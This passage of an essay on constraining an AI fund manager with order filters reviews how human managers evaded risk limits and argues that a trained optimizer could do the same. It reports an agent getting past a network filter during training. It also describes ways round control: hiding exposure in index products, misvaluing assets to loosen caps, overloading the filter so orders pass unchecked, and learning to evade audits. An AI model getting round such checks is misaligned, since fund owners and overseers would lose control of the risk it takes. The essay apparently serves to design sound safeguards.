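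It also can't assume that the model will find a way past the filter. The theorems describe where training ends up in small problems after unlimited experience, and a model can learn to use a gap only if it comes across the gap in training. Once training has stopped, a model learns nothing lasting from rejected orders. But it can read the rejection messages and may plan its next order accordingly, and none of these results covers that kind of planning.

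The evidence from large models comes mostly from their developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded models after they used unintended methods, which it says can reinforce the behaviour. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training in September 2026, although the reward signal correctly penalized this. These accounts show that agents sometimes get past limits in training, but they don't measure how often, or how much of the behaviour comes from the reward.

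A fund that trains its system in a simulated market can at least avoid rewarding the behaviour. The simulation's designers know every holding, including those the real filter would miss, so they can calculate the fund's true exposure to issuer A and give no reward for returns on exposure above 10 units. This works only for the kinds of exposure that the simulation includes.

### Larger losses within the limit

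An optimizer can also gain from a limit's wording without bypassing the filter. Banks and funds often limit value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a given period. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) analyzes how an investor maximizes expected utility when the probability of ending below some floor must be at most α.

The investor can pay for protection against each possible outcome separately, and protection costs most in the worst outcomes, because everyone wants money then. The limit caps the probability of ending below the floor at α, but not the size of the shortfall. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to insure fully against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones, with a total probability of α, uninsured.

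The table shows the results for an investor with 100 units of wealth, logarithmic utility, a floor of 90 and three possible outcomes. Relative to each outcome's probability, a unit of wealth costs twice as much in the worst outcome as in the bad one. The "99% limit" lets the investor end below the floor with a probability of 1%. The expected-loss limit caps the present value of all shortfalls below 90 at 1 unit.

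| Outcome | Probability | No limit | 99% limit | Expected-loss limit | Floor in every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 104.3 | 103.1 | 102.8 | 101.6 |
| Bad | 9% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Worst | 1% | 40 | 39.5 | 50 | 90 |

Under the 99% limit, the investor raises the bad outcome to exactly 90, partly by lowering the worst outcome from 40 to 39.5. A filter that checked this limit perfectly would pass the portfolio.

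Basak and Shapiro prove that this holds generally in their model. With a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, the expected loss in the worst outcomes is at least as large with the limit as without it. The difference was modest in the cases they calculated, where these losses were 101–110% of the unlimited investor's. The limit makes losses rarer, but it protects poorly against the large losses that most concern regulators.

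The investor's trading before the deadline can change more. When markets have fallen but the floor is still within reach, the investor may hold more shares than one without a limit, hoping to get back above the floor. In a version of the model where such investors help set prices, their buying makes falling markets more volatile, which matters for a public fund large enough to move prices.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) later found that adding the risk of sudden price jumps pushes the investor toward insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. The original proof assumes that the investor can buy protection against each outcome separately, which real markets allow only partly.

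Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected loss, which depends on both the probability and the size of a shortfall. In their model, an investor under this limit loses less in the worst outcomes than one with no limit, and never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks. In many of the realistic cases they calculated, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times larger under a value-at-risk limit than under an expected-loss limit.

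Like value at risk, the probabilistic shield for illiquid assets limits the probability of a breach but not its size. In the earlier example, a shield with a 5% threshold allows both 8.1 and 9 units, because each carries a 4% risk of a breach. An optimizer that earns more on illiquid assets will therefore choose 9. After a withdrawal of 20 units, 8.1 units would be 10.125% of the fund and 9 units would be 11.25%, which exceeds the 10% limit by ten times as much. A limit on the expected size of the excess would give the optimizer a reason to hold fewer illiquid assets.

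## How have human managers responded to hard limits?

Insurers, fund managers and banks have worked under outside limits for decades, and their records show what they do when a limit stops them from making a profit. If the manager of the public fund wanted more than the 10 units of illiquid assets its cap allows, it could respond in three ways. It could buy the riskiest assets that still count as liquid. It could change an asset's label, perhaps by having a private company list its shares on an exchange where nobody trades them. Or it could persuade the fund to calculate liquidity more generously.

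None of these responses necessarily breaks a rule. A manager who buys the riskiest permitted asset is adapting lawfully, while one who knowingly reports a false figure commits misconduct. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the measured risk stays within the limit while the real risk exceeds it.

### Riskier bonds with the same rating

US insurers must hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their investments. For bonds, the rules measure risk by credit rating. Suppose two bonds have the same rating, but one yields 4% and the other 5%. The higher yield probably reflects a risk that the rating doesn't capture, but an insurer can earn it without holding more capital.

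Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, tested whether insurers act on this. Insurers were the largest institutional owners of corporate and foreign bonds, with $2.3 trillion in 2010, more than mutual funds and pension funds together. The study compared bonds within each rating by yield and by the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if the issuer defaults, and measured how far insurers favoured the bonds that the market considered riskier.

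Insurers preferred highly rated bonds overall, as the capital rules encourage them to, but within each rating they favored bonds with higher yields and more expensive default swaps. In the 2013 version of the paper, Becker and Ivashina report that this held for newly issued bonds and for those already trading, and that differences in liquidity or maturity didn't explain it. Skill at finding underpriced bonds didn't explain it either, since the bonds insurers bought performed no better afterwards than others. They were also more volatile and more exposed to falls in the whole market.

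The tilt was stronger at insurers where the capital requirement was more binding or corporate governance was weak. CFA Institute's *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2016), a digest of the paper, adds that insurers whose shares had performed poorly tilted more. These are correlations, and struggling insurers may differ from healthy ones in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that a limit's shadow price determines how hard an optimizer looks for ways around it.

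Borrowers seem to have responded too. When insurers were reaching for yield, companies whose BBB bonds had high yields issued more bonds than companies whose BBB bonds had low yields. A large buyer with a known, coarse limit can therefore change what the market offers it. If the public fund counted every bond rated A as equally safe, banks would have a reason to design risky bonds that earned an A.

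In this case, the asset changed but its rating and the rule did not. The insurers broke no limit, so an order filter that enforced the capital rules perfectly would have allowed every purchase.

### Four listings in Guernsey

The Woodford Equity Income Fund, which opened in 2014, was a UCITS fund sold to the British public. It could hold at most 10% of its assets in unquoted securities, meaning those not listed and traded on an eligible market. Neil Woodford's firm, Woodford Investment Management (WIM), chose the investments. A separate company, Link Fund Solutions, administered the fund and was responsible for keeping it within the rules.

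Unquoted securities made up 9.82% of the fund by the end of November 2017, according to the FCA's 2024 notice on Link. Withdrawals of another 1.8% of the fund, paid out of its other assets, would have pushed it over the cap. Investors withdrew far more, which together with poor performance shrank the fund from about £10.1 billion in June 2017 to just over £3.5 billion in May 2019.

WIM stopped making new unquoted investments in August 2017. It told four portfolio companies, BenevolentAI, Industrial Heat, Ombu and Sabina Estates, that the fund was near its cap and that it couldn't give them more money unless their securities were listed. All four then listed shares on the International Stock Exchange in Guernsey. Link accepted the listings as eligible, so the shares stopped counting toward the cap. The fund still breached the cap in 2018, and again in 2019 when two of the companies lost their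 listings.

In this case, listing the shares changed how they were classified but didn't make them easier to sell. The FCA found only one recorded trade in any of the four companies' securities before the fund closed to withdrawals in June 2019, and no arm's-length dealing. In the public fund, a manager at a limit of 10 units of unlisted shares could have 4 of them listed, report 6 as unlisted, and buy 4 more. The fund would then own 14 units that it couldn't readily sell.

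Link did not know that WIM had discussed the cap with the companies. After the listings, Link kept estimating the shares' value itself and did not change their liquidity classification, so its own records never treated them as easy to sell. But the cap depended only on whether the shares were listed. A cap that counted any security without a genuine trade in the last three months would have been much harder to satisfy by listing shares.

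The FCA criticized Link for giving too little thought to the illiquid shares that the fund now held in addition to those within the 10% cap. It formally found that Link had acted without due skill and care and had treated investors unfairly. It did not penalize Link for classing the listings as eligible, and the listings may well have been lawful even though they defeated the purpose of the cap.

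### A new way to measure liquidity

Link also monitored how quickly the fund could sell its assets. It estimated this for each holding as

days to sell = shares held / (average daily trading volume × participation rate)

where the participation rate is the proportion of a day's trading that the fund could supply without moving the price. Link's main measure used 100%. An outside reviewer reported in October 2018 that 20–30% was typical in good conditions and 10% under stress, but Link didn't change the rate. The choice matters a great deal. If the fund owned 10 million shares in a company and 500,000 changed hands each day, selling them would take 20 days at a rate of 100% and 80 days at 25%.

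In May 2018, Link capped holdings that would take more than 180 days to sell at 35% of the fund, and those that would take more than 30 days at 70%. It intended these limits as a backstop while WIM rebalanced the portfolio, but according to the FCA, both firms came to treat them as an acceptable framework for running the fund. An optimizer would do the same, since a cap gives it no reason to stay well below the limit.

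In September 2018, WIM objected that Link's calculation used trading volumes from March 2017. The next month, Link switched to an average over the previous 12 months and began counting trading on all exchanges instead of only the main one. The measures it abandoned had been showing breaches of its thresholds. The new framework showed none, and Link did not tighten the thresholds to match.

This time the method of measurement changed, and there were respectable arguments for changing it. Link considered the old volumes "potentially unreliable" because they came from a short period at a fixed date. The FCA itself held that Link should have been counting trades on all exchanges. A more accurate measure can still loosen a limit if the threshold was right only for the old measure.

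Meanwhile, the proportion of the fund that WIM could have sold within seven days fell from 18% in July 2018 to 8% in June 2019, although investors had a right to their money within four days. The proportion fell largely because WIM sold its more liquid assets to pay them. Suppose a fund of 100 units can sell 18 within a week, and investors withdraw 10. If the manager sells 10 of those 18, it can sell 8 of the remaining 90 within a week, or 8.9%. If it sells a tenth of every holding instead, the proportion stays at 18%, but it has to start early because some holdings take months to sell.

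On 31 May 2019, Kent County Council asked to withdraw its entire holding, worth about £237 million. Link suspended the fund on the next working day, and it never reopened. The FCA calculated that investors still in the fund would have received £298 million more if all investors had shared equally in the proceeds of sales since November 2018. Link couldn't afford that sum and agreed, without admitting liability, to a scheme worth up to £230 million, including money from its parent company.

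In 2025, the FCA decided to fine WIM £40 million and Woodford £5.9 million, and to ban Woodford from senior manager roles and from managing retail investors' funds. It concluded that they had sold too many liquid investments and bought less liquid ones between July 2018 and June 2019. Woodford did not accept that he was responsible for overseeing the fund's liquidity. He and WIM referred the decisions to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings are provisional. The tribunal does not appear to have ruled by October 2026.

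In September 2026 the Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on another fund manager, Crispin Odey, but cut his fine from £1.84 million to £1.53 million, as Mishcon de Reya's *Examining The Upper Tribunal's Decision In Odey v FCA* (2026) reports.

### JPMorgan halves its measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office's trades in credit derivatives pushed it over that limit and the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million in January 2012. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new value-at-risk model that its own staff had developed, and its estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million.

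Both figures came from the same positions, so only the model had changed. If the new model halved every estimate, the limit would have had to fall from $95 million to $47.5 million to stay as strict. It stayed at $95 million, which on that assumption let the office take what the old model would have measured as $190 million of risk. The office kept adding to its positions, and the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion on them.

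Staff in the office thought the old model overstated their risk, and a separate group at the bank reviewed the new one before approving it. JPMorgan's internal review found that one of the new model's spreadsheets mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made changes in the rates look half as large as they were.

It's therefore hard to say how much of the reduction came from strategy, honest disagreement or error. An error is more likely to survive when it produces the number people want. If the mistake had doubled the estimate, the traders would have had a strong reason to look for it. A fund can reduce this bias by running the old and new measures on the same portfolio and resetting the threshold so that the portfolio is as close to the limit as before. If the old limit was too strict, the owner can then loosen it openly.

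### Banks that report their own risk

One bank's disaster can't show whether model changes of this kind are common. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for a pattern across large banks in the US, Europe and Canada. Under the international Basel rules of the time, a bank estimated the value at risk of its trading with its own model, and regulators set its capital requirement at a multiple of the result:

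capital = k × value at risk

The multiplier k started at 3. To discourage low estimates, regulators counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its estimate. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year was in the Green zone, and its k stayed at 3. A bank with five to nine was in the Yellow zone, and a bank with ten or more was in the Red zone, where k reached 4.

This test is weak against small understatements of value at risk. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is 100, its daily results follow a normal distribution, and it trades on 250 days a year. An accurate model at the 99% confidence level would then average 2.5 exceptions a year.

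| Reported value at risk | Capital when k = 3 | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of staying in the Green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 90 | 270 | 4.5 | 52% |
| 75 | 225 | 10.1 | 2% |

A bank that understates its risk by 10% saves 30 units of capital and still has an even chance of avoiding any penalty. One that understates it by 25% will almost certainly leave the Green zone, but even with the multiplier k at 4, it needs only 300 units, the same as an honest bank. The deterrent therefore has to come from the closer scrutiny and compliance costs that banks face outside the Green zone.

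Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of individual banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models should produce. But the average varied widely over time, from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

The main test compared each bank's equity capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. It controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that affected all of them. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions, an increase of more than twice the average number. Taking more risk wouldn't explain this, because a bank that reports its risk accurately should have an exception on one day in a hundred however much risk it takes. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations, after poor share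 returns, and when the financial system was under stress.

Weak banks may simply have had bad models, since a bank unprepared for the 2008 crisis could have both lost equity and kept underestimating its risk. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the line between Green and Yellow. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it has already faced many of the consequences of crossing. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below it.

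This is good evidence that banks responded to an incentive, provided that model quality doesn't also change abruptly at the threshold. That assumption seems plausible, although banks with five recent exceptions probably have somewhat worse models than banks with four. The study also found that reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when banks had little equity, which suggests that they used their discretion over volatility assumptions.

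Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova hand-collected data on how banks simulate losses, what holding period they use and how much history they include. Banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A bank can defend each of these choices on technical grounds, so misconduct would be hard to prove even where the pattern across banks is clear.

Regulators can also help firms improve a measured figure without reducing the underlying risk. In 2011, European authorities required banks to raise their capital ratios. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, found that banks raised them substantially by reducing "regulatory adjustments", the amounts they had to subtract from their capital. Book equity didn't rise to match, and the banks didn't become less risky. The size of these reductions varied widely between countries, which suggests that some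 national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

### What an AI manager would need to do the same

The insurers are the closest match for an AI fund manager because both choose among permitted assets, while the other cases depended on more than trading. If the filter sorts bonds by rating and the objective rewards yield, even a conventional portfolio program will buy the riskier bonds in each rating class.

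| Case | What moved | What an AI manager would need |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' bonds | The asset | Permission to trade |
| Woodford's Guernsey listings | The label | Influence over the companies it finances |
| Woodford's liquidity measure | The instrument | A say in how the overseer measures |
| JPMorgan and the banks' risk models | The instrument | Control of a model whose output sets the limit |

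The managers needed other people's cooperation to change how holdings were classified or how risk was measured. Four company boards agreed to list their shares, Link's staff agreed to the new liquidity measure, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new model. Any of them could have refused. An AI system with no way to reach such people would face the same obstacle, but it might not need much access. A language model could write a sound technical memo on why the fund should use 12-month trading volumes, and staff might accept it for the same reasons Link's staff accepted the new measure.

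Pressure probably also affects an AI manager much as it affected human ones. Insurers and banks distorted their risk measures most when capital was scarce, and an optimizer likewise gains most from uncounted risk when its limit binds tightly. A fund's filter is therefore likely to be tested hardest in bad years, when a breach would also do the most damage.

Delayed punishment may deter a learning agent even less than it deters a bank. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank short of capital will risk a later penalty for relief today. A learning agent makes the same tradeoff through its discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99 per trading day, a penalty that arrives 250 trading days later counts for 8% of its size. If training episodes last less than a year, the penalty may not count at all.

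### Careers, law and personal liability

Human managers have things to lose outside the portfolio, such as future pay, so penalties can deter them from breaching limits. Suppose a breach would earn a manager a £1 million bonus but carry a 10% chance of discovery, followed by a ban costing £20 million in future pay. The expected loss from the ban is £2 million, so a self-interested manager refrains. An AI system scored on the fund's return has no future pay to lose, but the people who deploy it can still face legal penalties, which gives them a reason to give it a strict filter.

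Human managers also have career reasons to evade limits, since poor results may lose them clients, a bonus or a job. The insurers and banks with falling share prices behaved as if such pressures mattered. An AI system doesn't fear being dismissed for poor results, but its designers could accidentally recreate part of the pressure, for instance with an objective that gives a large reward for beating a benchmark by the end of the year and nothing for coming close.

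Personal liability hasn't always restrained people either. Odey used his majority shareholding to remove his firm's executive committee twice while it was pursuing disciplinary action against him. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban* (2026) records the tribunal's finding that he lacked integrity. According to Mishcon de Reya, the tribunal based that finding on his removal of the committees. The case didn't involve a portfolio limit, but it shows that someone with enough authority can remove an overseer long before any legal penalty takes effect.

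The law often distinguishes adaptation from misconduct by what a person knew and intended. Investigators can read a trader's emails and question the trader under oath. A learned policy may hold no record of why it prefers one bond to another, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. For a fund, the existence of a risk the limits don't count matters more than the reason for it, because the loss will be the same.

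The famous cases also overstate how often hard limits fail. The Woodford fund and JPMorgan became well known because they lost so much money, while managers who stopped at a limit attracted no inquiry. The studies of insurers and banks avoid this bias by covering many institutions, but they may understate evasion because they can't detect it unless it led to unusual holdings or losses.

A fund can run an experiment on an AI manager that nobody could run on the banks. When it trains copies under different caps to estimate a shadow price, it can also measure how far each copy's real risk exceeds the risk that the filter counts. If the gap widens as the cap tightens, a bad risk model can't be the explanation, because every copy used the same one.

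## Who should control the filter, and who may change its rules?

Link and JPMorgan each, in effect, loosened a limit by changing how they measured risk. How firm an outside limit is depends on the easiest way to change its effect, even if the limit itself is hard to change. Suppose raising the issuer cap above 10 units takes an act of parliament, but a data clerk can record a subsidiary of issuer A as an unrelated company in an afternoon. The fund could then hold more than 10 units across issuer A and its subsidiary without anyone raising the cap.

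### Five powers over a filter

Someone has to write the filter's rules, classify the assets, supply the prices, grant overrides, and decide when to switch the filter off. The table shows what can go wrong if each power belongs to the AI system, or to portfolio managers who operate it and whose pay depends on returns.

| Power | Held by the AI system | Held by its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | It can set the cap at whatever level scores best | They can loosen a cap that costs them money and give a respectable reason |
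| Classifying assets | It can label a private loan "liquid" and buy more | They can pick the more convenient of two defensible labels |
| Supplying prices | It can make a capped holding look smaller | They can leave an old price in place |
| Granting overrides | Soft blocks no longer stop anything | They approve their own exceptions |
| Switching the filter off | No limit holds | They can prolong an outage in a profitable week |

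Few funds would deliberately give a trading system control of the off switch. They would more readily hand over classification and pricing, because these look like clerical work and a language model may do them fastest.

Suppose a fund worth 100 holds 10 in illiquid assets, exactly at its 10% cap, and the AI system supplies their value. If the system values them at 9, the fund appears to be worth 99 and the cap becomes 9.9, so the filter lets it buy another 0.9. The fund then holds illiquid assets with a true value of 10.9. Marking the assets down also lowers the fund's reported return, which discourages the system from doing this if its score depends on the same prices, but not if it depends on other prices.

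The owner should write the rules, and risk staff whose pay doesn't depend on returns should classify assets and decide on overrides. Prices should come from a supplier that the portfolio managers can't choose. Independent pricing is hard for private loans, because the team that negotiated a loan may be the only people who know its terms, but risk staff can at least revalue a random sample of these loans.

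An owner shouldn't hold every power over the filter either. A government that owns a fund and can grant overrides might use one to make the fund rescue a failing company before an election.

### A legal model from the brokerage business

The closest legal model for this kind of independence is the US market access rule mentioned earlier, SEC Rule 15c3-5. As Rashie summarizes it, a broker's controls must stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them, so a customer can't set the thresholds for its own orders.

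In the public fund, the AI system is in the customer's position. A similar rule would keep the system and its operators from changing the filter's thresholds, even if they thought the thresholds were wrong.

The rule applies to brokers, not asset managers, so it doesn't require a fund to protect its own filter this way. A broker's checks are also a poor substitute for the fund's own. A broker can stop an absurdly large order, but it usually doesn't know the fund's mandate or its other holdings. If the fund already owns 8 units of issuer A and buys 2 more through each of three brokers, none of the three orders looks unusual, and the fund ends up with 14 units.

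Rashie argues that a language model can't serve as the filter under this rule because its output is probabilistic, so the broker lacks exclusive control. This confuses control with reliability, since a broker that runs the model itself and lets nobody else change it could well have exclusive control of an unreliable filter. The better legal objection is that the rule also requires the controls to be "reasonably designed".

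Exclusive control also doesn't stop the party that holds it from loosening the limit. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is an example of what can happen when the owner loosens it.

### How Norway's fund excluded companies

Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics recommended exclusions to Norges Bank under criteria set by parliament and the Ministry of Finance. The ministry appoints the council's five members for four-year terms from the bank's nominations and sets the council's budget.

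The guidelines called for excluding every company that made products such as tobacco and certain weapons. They also allowed, but did not require, exclusion for conduct such as serious human rights violations. The council gave each company under assessment a chance to respond, and those facing exclusion for conduct could comment on a draft. If the bank excluded a company, the decision and the council's reasoning became public.

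The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's recommendation in those years. The bank excluded another 65 under a coal criterion without the council's involvement. In 17 cases the bank chose a milder measure than the council had recommended. It put seven companies under observation instead of excluding them and followed up the other ten through its influence as a shareholder. Outsiders could see these disagreements because both sides' views were published.

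### The suspension of November 2025

In the summer of 2025, the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the US maker of construction machinery. The council had concluded that Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers to commit serious violations of humanitarian law. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", according to Valori's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano cede alle pressioni statunitensi e apre alle armi*.

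On 4 November 2025, parliament asked the government to review the ethical framework. IPE reports that parliament also voted to suspend new recommendations and decisions on exclusion until a new framework was ready. Three days later the ministry replaced the old guidelines with interim ones, effective immediately.

The interim guidelines keep the old criteria but change what follows when a company meets them. The council can now only inform the bank of its assessments, which it doesn't publish. The bank can talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them within its ordinary investment mandate, but it can't add the company to the exclusion list. The council can still recommend lifting an existing exclusion, and the bank can still lift it, so the list can only shrink.

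An order filter enforcing this list would still have blocked every company on it, but would have passed orders for any company that the council would otherwise have had excluded. Testing the software could not have revealed the change, because it occurred in the procedure that supplies the names.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) gives several reasons: the most serious security situation since the Second World War, complex supply chains, and a blurred line between civilian and military technology. According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told the *Financial Times* that the aim was to avoid having to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, which would have undermined a broadly diversified fund.

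MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that ten companies, mostly US technology firms, made up over 20% of the value of the fund's share portfolio by October 2026. The government denied that it acted out of fear of upsetting the US, where the fund holds more than half its assets. The denial is hard to test because the companies that matter most to the fund's diversification are also American.

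NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* argues that the suspension leaves any large enough company effectively safe from divestment, whatever it does. Cecilie Hellestveit, a former council member, also objected, saying in August 2026 that Norway had lost influence over ethical investing (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

A government-appointed committee delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes the main ones. The council would keep assessing companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose the measure, normally trying to influence a company before excluding it. The committee also wants the reasons for exclusions to stay public. It would let the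 fund invest in nuclear weapons makers from allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals. He believed the old model had made exclusions consistent and kept politics out of them, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). As of late October 2026, the interim guidelines remained in force, and the bank had excluded no company on ethical grounds since they took effect. The public consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the government plans to put its own proposal to parliament in the spring.

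### Should a fund's limits be easy to change?

One argument for letting a legislature easily revise the limits is that the fund belongs to the public, and a limit that elected representatives can't change binds today's voters to an earlier parliament's judgment. Another is that conditions change. *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (Norwegian government, 2026) states that the framework must be adapted to the conditions in which the fund operates, and warns that others may read the fund's choices as Norwegian foreign policy.

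A mistaken ban also costs more when it covers larger companies. Suppose a ban covers shares worth 0.05 units of the public fund, and over a year they return 10 percentage points more than their replacements. The fund loses 0.005 units. If the ban covers technology companies worth 12 units, the same difference costs the fund 1.2 units a year, or 2.4 units if a parliament takes two years to lift the ban.

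The case for entrenching a limit is that it has to hold when it is expensive. A limit is only needed if it sometimes costs the fund money, and the owner feels the most pressure to loosen it when its shadow price, the return the fund would gain by relaxing it slightly, is high. If parliament lifts a limit whenever the cost passes a certain level, the limit has become a penalty term whose size parliament sets. Critics who complain that the largest companies are now safe from exclusion are in effect saying that this has happened in Norway.

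The legislature can also keep control of the criteria and let others apply them. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) describes how parliament endorses the framework and delegates operational investment decisions. The suspension formally followed this division, since parliament exempted no company by name. But if Stoltenberg's explanation is right, parliament changed a general rule because of how it would have affected three particular companies.

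The procedure for changing a limit can make loosening it slower than tightening it, without making either impossible. A stricter cap might take effect at once and a looser one after a year, unless a large majority votes to shorten the wait. Norway's interim guidelines instead make loosening easier, since they still allow exclusions to be lifted but no longer allow new ones.

An expiry date on the suspension would also help. The suspension lasts until a new framework is in place, which will take about a year and a half if parliament acts in spring 2027. If it had lapsed after 12 months, the government would have needed a new majority to extend it, which might have been difficult. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the leader of the Socialist Left, one of the parties the minority government relies on to pass its budget, called the pause a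 mistake.

Parliament could also have frozen purchases during the review, so that the fund kept its shares in any company the council identified but bought no more. That would have avoided the forced sales Stoltenberg feared, though the fund would have drifted from its index.

Linking the criteria to outside standards is a weaker way to entrench them. The Norwegian trade union confederation, LO (2026), says Stoltenberg told it the new framework will be based on UN and OECD standards for business conduct. Norway can't rewrite those standards alone, although it can decide how strictly to apply them.

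An AI manager adds to the pressure to loosen limits because it can report every quarter how much return each limit cost, while nobody can measure the benefit of the banned list as precisely. The manager's figure depends on its own forecasts, so the fund should have someone else estimate the cost. Even when that estimate is accurate, the owner should expect the comparison of cost and benefit to favour loosening.

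I would keep some parts of the filter easy to change. If compliance staff find that a rule's code doesn't match the mandate, they should be able to correct it the same day, as long as the owner sees the change and its effect on the current portfolio.

### When the filter fails or lacks data

A filter that stops working either fails closed, blocking every order until someone repairs it, or fails open, letting every order through unchecked.

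Failing closed is usually cheap. Suppose the fund planned to trade 0.5 units today, and a day's delay costs 0.2% of that, or 0.001 units. If there is a 1% chance that an unchecked day includes a faulty order costing 5 units, failing open has an expected cost of 0.05 units, or 50 times as much. Failing closed can be expensive when the owner is withdrawing money. If the owner is withdrawing 20 units and prices fall by 3% on the day the fund can't sell, the delay costs 0.6 units, and the fund may miss the payment.

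A small backup program that only lets the fund sell what it owns could cover most such days. It would need last night's list of holdings and a running count of today's sales, so that the AI system couldn't sell the same shares twice and end up with a short position. Selling for cash rarely breaks any of the fund's three limits. But the backup would block purchases, so it could leave a hedge half finished.

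These figures are based on a fixed chance of failure, but an optimizer may be able to change that chance. Suppose the filter passes any basket of orders that it can't check within ten seconds. A system that earns more when its orders go through unchecked could learn in training to send baskets too large to check in time. If the filter instead blocks baskets it can't check in time, the system loses those trades and has an incentive to keep its baskets small.

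The same applies when a single piece of data is missing. If the filter treats unlabelled assets as liquid, the AI fund manager has an incentive to buy them. The filter should instead block these purchases and alert someone who can supply the label. A made-up value is worse than a missing one, as Citigroup's trader found when the trading system filled in a missing price as −1.

Blocking everything unknown isn't always practical. The Norwegian fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, and the council assessed a little over 1,000 cases in 11 years. At that pace, the council would need more than 70 years to clear every company before the fund could invest. Its list therefore has to fail open, which means the fund can hold a company until someone finds a reason to exclude it. Even for tobacco, where the criterion is clear, the council doubts that its data providers cover the whole portfolio.

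### Reviewing blocked orders

Each blocked order is a record of what the optimizer would have done. Suppose the filter blocked 30 orders last month. If 22 came on one morning when a price feed was down, staff should repair the feed. If another six were for bonds of a company that issuer A had just bought, the optimizer's list of company groups is out of date.

The last two were orders for an index product with most of its money in issuer A, and both came on the day the fund's direct holding of A reached 10 units. These two matter most of the 30 because the optimizer may be finding other ways to own A, and the filter may not check the holdings inside the next product it tries. Someone outside the portfolio team should do this review, since the operators have a reason to call every block a data problem.

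The fund could also add each month's blocked orders to the training data with a penalty, and repeat this until the blocks stopped. Some of this training is useful, because an optimizer that knows the cap can account for it when planning trades. But the penalty applies only to exposure that the filter counts. Two versions of the system could produce identical logs, both going from 30 blocks a month to none, while one holds 10 units of issuer A and the other holds 10 directly and 4 more through products that the filter misses.

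The fund would then need a separate audit to identify versions with hidden exposure, and it could make that audit less reliable too by training on its findings. Suppose one version in five has hidden exposure, and the audit catches 80% of those without false alarms. A version that passes then has about a 5% chance of having hidden exposure. If staff also train the system on the audit's findings, and it learns to hold its extra exposure where the audit catches only 20% of cases, that chance rises to about 17%.

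A fund can reduce this problem by training the system only on its true exposure in a simulated market, and using the live filter's log and the audit only for evaluation. Even then, choosing among many versions by their audit results gradually favours versions whose breaches the audit misses. Staff can also keep a copy of the system from before the training and run it on the same market data without letting it trade. From the copy's blocked orders, they could still see what the objective rewards after the trained version has stopped proposing such orders.
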